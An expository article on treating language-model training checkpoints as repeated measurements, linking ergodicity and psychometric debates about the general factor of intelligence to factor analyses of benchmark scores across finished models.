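# Training checkpoints as repeated measurements of one language model: what they show about how its capabilities are structured

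## What checkpoints are, and how a training run resembles a developing person

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that start out random and change during training. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The model processes billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and after each batch an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Each adjustment is called a training step.

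Loss measures a model's prediction error. In *How a model got its weights*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word is "sugar". The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training curves plot the average loss over thousands of tokens, and Trott points out that this average combines grammar, word meaning and whatever else goes into prediction. To separate them, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

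A checkpoint is a copy of all of a model's weights, saved at some step of training. Loading it restores the model as it was at that step, so researchers can give it any test, including tests written after the training. A run is one complete training of one model from one starting set of weights. Its seed is the random number that fixes those starting weights, the order of the data, or both.

### A table with three directions

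Any model's score can be written as *x(i, j, t)*, the score of training run *i* on task *j* at training step *t*. Fixing *t* at the end of training gives a table of finished models by tasks, while fixing *i* gives a table of one model's checkpoints by tasks. Most claims about how machine capabilities are related come from finished models, much as most claims about human intelligence come from testing many people once.

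The invented scores below contain a piece of each slice. Model D belongs to both.

| | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, finished | 40 | 25 |
| Model B, finished | 50 | 20 |
| Model C, finished | 60 | 50 |
| Model D, finished | 70 | 45 |
| Model D, three quarters through | 72 | 35 |
| Model D, halfway | 74 | 15 |
| Model D, a quarter through | 68 | 5 |

Correlation measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we subtract each column's average from its scores, multiply the two differences in each row, average the products, and divide that average by both columns' standard deviations. Across the four finished models the correlation is 0.79, so models with higher reading scores mostly have higher calculation scores too. Across the four checkpoints of model D it is 0.14.

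Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of task scores that accounts for the most total variation. For two tasks on a common scale with a positive correlation *r*, the best single sum accounts for a share of (1 + *r*)/2. That share is 89% for the finished models and 57% for the checkpoints, compared with 50% for two unrelated tasks. Factor analysis also assumes a cause. It treats each score as a hidden quantity, the factor, multiplied by a task-specific number called a loading, plus a remainder specific to the task. With standardised scores and a single factor, the correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their loadings, and working out the loadings takes at least three tasks. A factor that accounts for much of the shared variation in many tasks is called a general factor.

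Both methods work the same way whether the rows are models or checkpoints. The dimension they return describes how models differ in the first case and how one model changed in the second. Reading and arithmetic scores can therefore correlate across finished models without rising together within one model. In the invented table, Model D reads nearly as well as it ever will by a quarter of the way through training, and its arithmetic improves later. Statisticians use the term ergodicity for the condition under which comparisons across models and across checkpoints must agree, and nothing guarantees that it holds here.

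The within-run correlation also depends on which stretch of training a study covers, and this can matter as much as the choice of model. Including model D's untrained starting point, with scores of 25 and 0, raises its correlation from 0.14 to 0.59, because both scores are low at the start and higher afterwards.

### The public checkpoint collections

For a long time outsiders could see little of how a model changed during training, because developers mostly published only the finished weights. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the open model families of the day and found none that offered more than 30 checkpoints for every one of its models. Their own suite, from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 for each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000. All the models trained on the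 same data in the same order, apart from a second set that used a version with near-duplicates removed. The shared order matters when comparing sizes, because at any given step the small and the large model have trained on the same text.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained each of five small model sizes nine more times, each with a new seed. A new seed changes the starting weights. It also changes the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffles documents before cutting them up. Repeated runs of larger models are harder to find. The paper mentions ten 7B runs by another team, but their checkpoints are not public.

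Several groups have published larger single runs. *LLM360* (2023) introduced Amber, and Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the OLMo series. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation of OLMo, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third. The Swiss project Apertus released its first models in September 2025. Its newest report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), covers the continued training of those models on images and sound, again with intermediate checkpoints.

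| Collection | Sizes | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B, each in two versions | 300 billion | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14M to 410M, ten seeds each | 300 billion | 154 per run, about 7,000 of them new |
| Amber | 7B | 1.3 trillion | 360, numbered 0 to 359 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | at least every 1,000 steps |
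| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9 trillion, plus two shorter stages | about every 4 billion tokens (7B) |
| Apertus 1.0 | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion | about every 210 billion tokens (8B) |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | a further 4 trillion (8B) and 2 trillion (70B) | major intermediate checkpoints |

Another new release, the 16B model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), comes with checkpoints from each major training stage. These allow before-and-after comparisons but are hardly enough for a growth curve.

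The spacing between checkpoints limits what a collection can show. The intervals for Olmo 3 and Apertus come from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). A single Apertus interval, at 210 billion tokens, is more than two thirds the length of an entire Pythia run. Wide spacing loses the most detail at the start of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the readout, the last layer of weights, which turns a model's internal state into token probabilities. In Pythia this layer reorganises most sharply between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly the first hundredth of training. The paper leaves Olmo 3 out of this analysis because that model has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, and TinyLlama, another open model, because its first checkpoint is at step 5,000.

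Researchers also test far fewer checkpoints than exist. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples 21 from an Olmo 3 main stage of 1,413,814 steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 from each of nine models, all from Pythia, OLMo or LLM360. A typical study of development therefore tests a handful of models at a couple of dozen points in training, and they are often the same models that earlier studies used.

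### Where the comparison with a person holds, and where it breaks

A training run resembles a developing person closely enough for the comparison to be useful. Both have a starting state, a sequence of experiences and a history in which later changes build on earlier ones. Trott compares checkpoint research with the study of infant milestones, where psychologists ask which abilities change together and whether one always comes before another.

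A child may understand a word well before saying it, and this long-standing difficulty in child research has a counterpart in language models. *Learning to Read Out* reports that by step 512, a simple classifier trained on the internal state of Pythia's 6.9B model could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb form was still at chance. A low early score can therefore mean either that the information is missing or that it is present but the output layer cannot yet use it.

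Repeated testing, on the other hand, is much cleaner with checkpoints than with people. Someone who sits the same exam twice may remember the questions, whereas running a benchmark on a checkpoint doesn't change its weights. But if the questions and answers are on the web, a later checkpoint may have trained on them, and its higher score then reflects that exposure. Ettinger and colleagues warn of evaluation questions turning up in the data of late training stages.

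Researchers can create a branch of a training run by copying a checkpoint and continuing training under changed conditions, while keeping the original for comparison. This is close to returning a ten-year-old to the age of six to try a different school, which nobody can do. To continue training faithfully, researchers must restore the optimiser's running averages of its past adjustments as well as the model's weights. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, restored both for an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint and trained it for one more step at various batch sizes and learning rates, each time from the same point. The model's answers to their test questions barely changed.

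Ai2 reran the early training of its 1B model from the original starting weights to get more closely spaced checkpoints. In *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, it cautioned that performance might differ slightly from the original run because training on large clusters is not fully deterministic. A rerun is something like an identical twin with an almost identical upbringing.

Unlike a person, some models do not develop along a single path. For the last stage of OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues trained three continuations on 50 billion tokens each, in different orders, and averaged their weights. The 13B and 32B models are each an average of four continuations. The finished models are therefore not checkpoints from any one continuation.

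Finished models are also an odd population to study. A psychologist can at least try to sample people at random, but public models are the ones organisations chose to build and release, and many are closely related. Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 would fill two rows in a table of finished models, although one is a later state of the other. The eight sizes of Pythia share their training data, its order and most of their design. Developers also use test scores to decide what to improve. Walsh and colleagues added synthetic mathematics data late in training specifically to repair weak mathematical skills. If well-funded teams repair every weakness they can measure, scores will correlate across finished models partly because of how the teams work, regardless of how the abilities are related inside a model.

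The "individual" in this comparison could be a run, a recipe (the data, design and settings that many runs share) or a whole family of model sizes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, observe that researchers often make this choice without noticing, as when they average over seeds and so treat the differences between seeds as noise. Their example is tracing a behaviour back to the training texts responsible for it. Some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, which gives an answer about the recipe. Others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each text affected that one model. Because later data has more influence, the two answers can differ, and both may be right. From here on, the individual is the run unless a study's design requires another choice.

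### The case for studying the process

A position paper by Biderman and colleagues argues that a finished model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to explain that process. Asking why a model gave a certain answer is useful to the company selling it, but learning why it developed that behaviour could yield an explanation that applies to every model the same training would produce. The paper proposes judging progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before a run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

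Their best examples are cases where people drew the wrong conclusions from a finished model. Some image-recognition networks contain units that respond to only one class of object, and these once seemed key to how the networks work. Later studies found that such units harm performance and are left over from early training. In work on memorisation, a large model's intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller finished models at predicting what it would have memorised by the end of training, though neither was reliable.

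One objection is that engineering does not need a theory of how capabilities develop, since large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training have produced steadily better systems without one. Biderman and colleagues grant this success, but answer that developers cannot foresee failures and that what worked at one scale is a poor guide to the next. This seems only partly convincing as an argument that engineering needs a theory, since the systems did get better, and the one thing the field routinely predicts before training, the loss, is predicted from fitted curves without such a theory.

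The reply is weaker than it looks, because engineers already rely on assumptions about development when they choose a recipe from small or partial runs. *Learning to Read Out* shows how that can go wrong. In a 31M-parameter model, quadrupling the readout layer's learning rate put the loss 1.20 below the baseline at 0.27 billion tokens, but by 10 billion tokens all the variants were within 0.06 of each other. A team that chose its recipe by the early loss would have gained almost nothing by the later point. The experiment used a very small model and one run per condition, so it gives little evidence about how often real development teams make this mistake.

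## When findings about many individuals hold for one: theory and human evidence

Psychologists have long had to choose between comparing many individuals and following one, and the two approaches can give opposite results. Across typists, for example, speed and errors correlate negatively, because experienced typists are both faster and more accurate. Within one typist the correlation is positive, because people make more mistakes when they type faster than usual. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow this example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker to explain two terms. Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in combined data differs from, or even reverses, the trend in the subgroups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of applying a group's trend to its members. An office manager would commit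 this fallacy by concluding from the group data that staff would make fewer errors if they typed faster.

### Separating differences between people from changes within them

A score from repeated testing has two parts. For individual *i* on task A at time *t*,

*x(i, A, t) = m(i, A) + d(i, A, t)*

where *m* is the individual's average over all the tests and *d* is the deviation from that average at time *t*. An individual's deviations always add up to zero.

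Covariance splits in the same way. It is the average product in the formula for correlation, before the division by the standard deviations. Suppose researchers pool every test of every individual. Each score on A differs from the overall mean *M(A)* by an amount that is fixed for the individual, *m(i, A) − M(A)*, plus the deviation *d(i, A, t)*. The same goes for B. Multiplying the difference on A by the difference on B gives four products. Two of them multiply a fixed amount by a deviation, and over one individual's tests these cancel out, because the deviations do. If everyone takes the same number of tests, what remains is

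pooled covariance = covariance of the individual averages + average covariance within individuals

An invented example of three people, each tested three times on both tasks, shows how much the two parts can differ. Each pair gives the score on A, then the score on B.

| | Average | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | (40, 40) | (35, 45) | (40, 40) | (45, 35) |
| Person 2 | (50, 50) | (45, 55) | (50, 50) | (55, 45) |
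| Person 3 | (60, 60) | (55, 65) | (60, 60) | (65, 55) |

People with higher averages on A also have higher averages on B, and the between-person correlation is 1. Each person's scores deviate from their own averages by (−5, +5), (0, 0) and (+5, −5). Any gain on one task comes with an equal loss on the other, so the within-person correlation is −1. Across all nine pairs of scores, the correlation is 0.6.

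| | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1 |
| Within | 16.7 | 16.7 | −16.7 | −1 |
| Pooled | 83.3 | 83.3 | 50 | 0.6 |

The between-person and within-person variances and covariances add up to the pooled ones, but the pooled correlation is an average of the two correlations, each weighted by its share of the variance. Here 80% of the variance lies between people, so the pooled correlation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the within-person deviations were twice as large, the pooled correlation would fall to zero, though the two correlations would still be 1 and −1. A pooled correlation therefore depends partly on how much people fluctuate.

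This matters even for studies that test everyone only once. If the three people all took test 1 on the same day, the correlation that day would be 1. In practice, one person takes the test on a good morning and another after sleeping badly, so each score is the person's average plus their deviation at the time. If the timing is unrelated to people's averages, the covariance in a large sample approaches the pooled covariance. A study that tests each person once therefore mixes differences between people's averages with variation within each person, and researchers can only separate the two by testing the same people again.

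### Ergodicity and why learning breaks it

In an ergodic process, a long record of one person gives the same statistics as a snapshot of many people. A process is ergodic if it meets two conditions. The first is homogeneity, which means that the same dynamics hold in every individual, with the same mean, variances and dependence of one score on another. The second is stationarity, which means that these quantities stay constant over time. The psychologist Peter Molenaar urged his field to take ergodicity seriously in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with the single case. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell conclude that psychological processes rarely meet the two conditions, and that when they don't, analyses of differences between people provide no information about the individual.

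The conditions are stricter than they may sound, because any trait, meaning a lasting difference between people, violates homogeneity by definition. The three invented people fail it because their averages differ. *Ergodic subspace analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) uses a looser definition that concerns only the covariances, under which a structure is ergodic if the pattern of covariances between persons is identical to the pattern within a person over time. People may then differ permanently, as long as the differences between them follow the same pattern as the changes within each person. This looser definition is the relevant one for the structure of abilities, and the invented people fail it too.

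Learning breaks stationarity even if everyone learns in exactly the same way. Suppose every child in a population scores 20 on a reading test at age six, 40 at eight and 60 at ten. Their dynamics are identical, so homogeneity holds. But a psychologist who tests a class of eight-year-olds finds no variation, while one who follows a single child from six to ten finds scores from 20 to 60. An average over that child's record doesn't describe the child at any lasting stage.

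A longer record does not help, because it contains more growth. Researchers often fit a growth curve and analyse the residuals, which may be close to stationary. They then learn about fluctuations around the growth but little about the growth itself, and their results depend on which curve they chose. If two abilities support each other's development over several years, removing the growth may also remove the evidence of that support.

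### Whether a factor found between people exists in any one of them

Psychologists infer the general factor of intelligence, *g*, from differences between people. They test many people once and find that nearly all the scores correlate positively. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that this finding does not imply that each person has some amount of general intelligence that produces that person's answers.

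A latent variable is a hidden quantity, such as a factor, and test scores should not correlate among people with the same value of it. Borsboom and his co-authors point out that such a model can mean two different things about an individual. Suppose John's intelligence is two standard deviations below average, and the model gives people at his level a 0.7 probability of answering a certain question correctly. John may have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of the people at his level may be certain to get it right and the other 30% certain to get it wrong. Testing each person once gives the same data either way. To decide between the two interpretations, someone would have to ask John the question many times and erase his memory after each attempt.

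Their central argument assumes that a cause must covary with its effect. In a model of many people tested once, each person has one fixed position on the factor. Because that position doesn't vary, it can't covary with the person's answers and so can't cause them. Differences in position between people can still cause differences in their scores. The factor may therefore explain why Einstein would outscore John without being something inside Einstein that produces his answers.

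Borsboom and colleagues think that the natural defense of intelligence as a cause of Einstein's score relies on comparing him with someone else. The defense is that he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, and that this is all anyone means by a cause. To give "less intelligent" a meaning, they say, one has to imagine Einstein with John's level of intelligence, or a fruit fly's, and the claim then only repeats what is known about the difference between Einstein and John or between humans and flies. For height, the dimension within a person and the dimension between persons coincide, because making one person taller has the same effect on reach as replacing that person with somebody taller. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf, and giving him platform shoes would test this. Researchers would have to study individuals over time to show whether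 the two dimensions also coincide for intelligence.

A model's good fit to a population does not make it likely that the model holds for most individuals in that population. Molenaar and co-workers simulated people whose scores followed factor models with different numbers of factors. When they analysed everyone's scores from a single time together, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, although most of the individuals had a different structure.

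The paper also describes Einstein solving a test item. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, searches his memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes down 13. This account includes perception, working memory and insight, but not intelligence. Two people with equal test scores may fail an item for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and another because he cannot rotate shapes in his mind. Intelligence is therefore not shorthand for such processes in the way that temperature is shorthand for the motion of molecules, since a thermometer reading reflects the same kind of process every time.

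The factor can still be real. Borsboom and colleagues describe it as a property of the population that its members lack, much as a country can have income inequality although no single citizen does. They also sort psychological quantities into three kinds by how they behave within individuals. Locally homogeneous quantities, perhaps including mood and arousal, have the same structure within each person as between people. Locally heterogeneous ones have a clear structure across the population but different structures in different people. Locally irrelevant ones are so stable that repeated tests of one person would yield little except measurement error. They find it slightly embarrassing for psychology that nobody can say with confidence which kind intelligence is.

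*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) describes and answers an objection from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, who held that a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one individual. In the causal framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a causal claim is a claim about what would happen if someone set the cause to a new value. Weinberger therefore argued that if variation in *g* causes variation in test scores, changing John's *g* must change John's scores.

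Borsboom replies that a position on *g* is purely relative. If John is one standard deviation above the mean, that means only that 84% of people are below him. One could move him to the average by impairing him, or by leaving him alone and raising everyone else by one standard deviation. Raising everyone else satisfies Pearl's rules for an intervention but changes nothing in John's head. Likewise, Vincenzo Nibali could have finished second in the 2014 Tour de France because somebody else rode faster.

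The reply keeps the 2003 argument logically consistent, but only by relying on an unusual kind of effect. After the others improve, John still answers the same 40 questions correctly, and only his score relative to theirs has dropped. Hardly anyone who looks for genes for intelligence has that sort of effect in mind. Borsboom concedes this and calls the purely between-person reading unsatisfying. Data on differences between people still cannot establish that a general factor operates within individuals, however often researchers replicate the data. The premise that a person's position is constant is part of the model with a single time of testing. Once researchers observe people who change, they can look for a general factor within them and may find one.

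Researchers disagree about how much evidence such a search needs. Fisher and colleagues write that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that findings can also carry over without ergodicity, once researchers control for the ways in which people differ or change. The people in the invented trio, for example, have different averages, so the process is not ergodic. But once a researcher subtracts each person's average, all three follow exactly the same pattern, so findings about person 1's deviations also hold for person 3.

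Adolf and Fried add that randomised experiments can help in drawing conclusions about individuals from group data. Random assignment balances unknown differences between the treated and untreated groups, so the measured effect holds for the average person, as long as it is stable over time. This is more informative than a correlation, but the average effect may still not match any individual's. If a drug raises scores by 10 points in half of its users and lowers them by 4 in the other half, its average effect is +3, although no user's score changes by that amount.

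### How growth can produce a general factor without a common cause

Borsboom and colleagues left open what kind of processes within individuals could produce a general factor across them. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues offered an answer known as mutualism. They compare a mind to a lake. Suppose ecologists measured the water quality, plants and fish of many lakes and found that all the measures correlated positively. The ecologists would be unlikely to conclude that lakes have a general lake factor, because they know that good conditions for one species can help others thrive.

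In the model, a person has a number of cognitive processes, such as memory or reasoning skills, and each helps the others to grow. If *i* and *j* now number the processes inside one person, and *x*ᵢ is the level of process *i*, its rate of growth is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

with the sum running over all the other processes *j*. The first term is ordinary S-shaped growth, fast at the start and slowing down as *x*ᵢ approaches a ceiling *K*ᵢ set by the person's resources for that process. The number *a*ᵢ sets the speed. The second term is the help from other processes, and *M*ᵢⱼ gives the strength of the help that *j* provides to *i*. Better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Speeds, ceilings and starting levels vary from person to person, while the *M*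 values are the same for everyone.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Each process ends up at its own ceiling plus a contribution from all the others, regardless of the processes' speeds or starting levels.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 processes in 1,000 people. They compared mutualism with the traditional explanation, in which a general factor raises all of a person's resources together.

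| Simulation | Resources *K* | Interactions *M* | Correlations between final levels | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | independent | 0 | near 0 | none |
| Common cause | correlated at 0.5 | 0 | near 0.5 | one |
| Mutualism | independent | all 0.05 | near 0.5 | one |

Simple algebra confirms the last row. With 16 processes and every *M* at 0.05, the final level of each process is (*K*ᵢ + 0.2*T*)/1.05, where *T* is the sum of the person's 16 ceilings. Because every final level includes *T*, the final levels correlate at 0.51 even though the ceilings are uncorrelated.

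Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish *T* from *g* because *T* is only a sum. One person may have a high total because of excellent resources for memory, another because of language, and a third because nothing is especially weak, so *T* does not correspond to any single property of the brain. An intervention would also distinguish mutualism from a common cause. In the mutualism simulation, raising one process's ceiling by 1 eventually raises that process by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. In the common-cause simulation, it raises that process by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Correlations between fully developed adults cannot distinguish this version of mutualism from a one-factor model with equal loadings, because both imply exactly the same covariances. Other versions of mutualism, such as one where each process helps only its neighbours in a circle, do not match any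 factor model.

The general factor still appears when the *M* values are random and about 5% of them are negative, so that some processes hinder each other, and when many are zero. If the interactions are stronger within four groups of processes (0.08) than between them (0.02), the simulation produces four group factors with a general factor above them, which is closer to the pattern found in real intelligence tests.

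The result is more sensitive to the average strength of the interactions. With 16 processes and equal interactions of 0.02 instead of 0.05, the same algebra gives a correlation of only 0.07. Above about 0.067, the processes grow without limit, so the 0.05 needed for a correlation of 0.5 is three quarters of the strength at which the basic model breaks down. Versions with a little random noise avoid this runaway growth. But nobody had measured the interaction strengths in people, so the simulations show only that mutualism could produce a general factor.

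The mutualism model also explains a finding that theories of *g* had mostly not addressed. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18. In the model, early levels depend on starting points and growth speeds, which don't affect where a person ends up, so early scores should predict little about the final level and later scores progressively more.

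Mutualism also predicts that if the processes start out uncorrelated and interactions build up the correlations, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for such a rise in data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, using the share of variance in the total score that is due to the general factor. The share rose only weakly from age 2.5 to about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. The study counts against a simple version of mutualism in which most of the interaction happens after early childhood. It is weaker evidence against mutualism in general, partly because the tests differed by age and partly because interactions before age 2.5 could already have produced much of the correlation.

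The simulations also give a clear example of non-ergodicity. With neither mechanism present, final levels are uncorrelated across people. But within each simulated person, all 16 processes rise from near zero to their ceilings at about the same time, so they correlate strongly during growth even though none of them boosts another. Like a correlation between individuals, a correlation over time within one individual does not prove that the processes share a common cause or interact.

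Later work extended the approach beyond the original equation. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) presents mechanistic models as a way to join the study of how cognition works in general with the study of how people differ, two branches of psychology that Lee Cronbach had found divided in 1957.

### What repeated testing of people has found

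Direct tests of ergodicity need many measurements of many people. Fisher and colleagues found six existing data sets of this kind, most of them on mood and anxiety. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 100 four times a day for 30 days. Another contained heart measurements from 69 people in a sleep study, averaging 925 observations each. The largest came from a Dutch diary project, from which the researchers used data from 535 people who had completed at least 44 entries.

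Their method treats the data as a grid with a row for each occasion and a column for each person. Each column gives the correlation between two variables, such as worry and depressed mood, within one person over time, and each row gives it across people on one occasion. The table shows the average of each kind of correlation, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Data set and pair of variables | Within persons | Across persons |
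|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression: depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Anxiety and depression: depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Anxiety and depression: fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Sleep study: heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Personality disorders: positive and negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
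| Depression drug trial: positive and negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Mindfulness trial: positive and negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Dutch diaries: calm positive and negative mood | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Dutch diaries: aroused positive and negative mood | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

The average within-person correlation always has the same sign as the correlation across people, and in several rows the two are nearly equal. The large gaps are in the symptoms of anxiety and depression, where the correlation across people is up to twice the typical within-person correlation. Individuals also differ widely from these averages. For worry and depressed mood, the within-person correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. For some people, fear and avoidance were unrelated, which matters because a standard treatment for phobias is based on the assumption that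 reducing avoidance will reduce fear.

Chance does not explain this spread. If everyone's true correlation were 0.47, estimates from about 130 observations per person would have a standard deviation of around 0.07, whereas Fisher and colleagues found 0.23. Successive ratings resemble each other, which makes the estimates less precise than this calculation implies, but the spread was almost the same (0.22) after the researchers removed the dependence of each rating on earlier ones.

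Fisher and colleagues stress that correlations varied two to four times as much within individuals as within groups. This ratio calls for more caution, because each group correlation already summarises dozens of people and so will be fairly steady from one occasion to the next, however much its members differ. A related comparison, in which scores vary about eight times as much within persons as between them, seems to be a product of averaging. For depressed mood, the within figure is 22 points on a 100-point scale and the between figure is 2.8. It is hard to believe that people differed so little in a sample where more than half had a disorder. An average over 78 people would vary by about that much, since 22 divided by the square root of 78 is 2.5, so the between figure appears to describe group averages. The solid finding is that correlations differ from one individual to another, which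 does not depend on either ratio.

For abilities rather than moods, the main evidence is the COGITO study in Germany, in which 101 younger and 103 older adults worked on nine cognitive tasks in 100 daily sessions. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger first used it to ask whether people have good and bad days. Systematic variation from day to day was reliable but small, and most of what feels like a bad day comes from fluctuations on shorter timescales. The older adults scored lower on average but were more consistent across days.

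In 2020 Schmiedek, Lövdén, von Oertzen and Lindenberger used the younger adults' data to compare the structure of abilities within and between persons. The general factor was much less prominent within individuals than between them. The structure also differed from person to person, and the researchers concluded that the between-person structure cannot substitute for the structures within persons. Working memory contributed the most shared variation at both levels.

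This result clearly fails the looser definition of ergodicity, and it concerns the factor on which the debate has centred. Its implications about causes are less clear. If true day-to-day changes are small, random error makes up more of the variation within a person than between persons, and error weakens correlations. For example, if daily changes in two abilities had a correlation of 0.9, but only a fifth of the daily variation in each score were real, the observed correlation would be 0.18. Unless an analysis corrects fully for such error, a weak general factor within persons may partly reflect how little adults change from day to day.

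Six months of data from adults also show little about how abilities develop. The participants had been using their memory and reasoning for decades, and mutualism predicts that most of the interaction between processes would be over by then. The 100 practice sessions gave them something new to learn, but much less than children learn as they grow up. A COGITO-scale study of how intelligence develops would need to test the same children frequently over many years, with tasks that suit both toddlers and teenagers.

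The structure of differences between people can also partly match the structure of variation within each person. Von Oertzen and colleagues developed a method that sorts combinations of tasks into those that vary mainly between people, those that vary mainly within them, and those that matter about equally at both levels. A strong general factor between people can therefore coexist with narrower dimensions, such as working memory, on which people differ from each other in much the same way as each person varies over time.

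## What comparisons of finished models say about capability structure

Finished language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, just as people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others. The studies below all contradict an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as underlying many leaderboards, which is that each benchmark measures a separate ability and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. These studies treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as test questions, an analogy that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls mathematical rather than cognitive.

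### One large factor, found many times

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to infer capability structure from finished models, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that capabilities are not monolithic, because three factors fitted best: comprehension, reasoning, and next-token prediction. Instruction tuning, which trains a finished model to follow requests, was associated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower prediction scores (−0.50). The fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way. The three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could partly explain all three.

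*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covers 591 models and 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac expected the scores to reflect four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but that structure failed. A structure with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the difference to reliable measurement, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. They also concede that their tests were a narrow set. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

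*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks.

Newer and larger samples give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in the scores of 156 models, and all ten benchmarks loaded on it above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, and at most three components larger than chance would produce. Three other studies looked more closely at where the factor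 comes from: *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | factor analysis | 33% (the other two: 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | 65.6% |
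| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | principal components | nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
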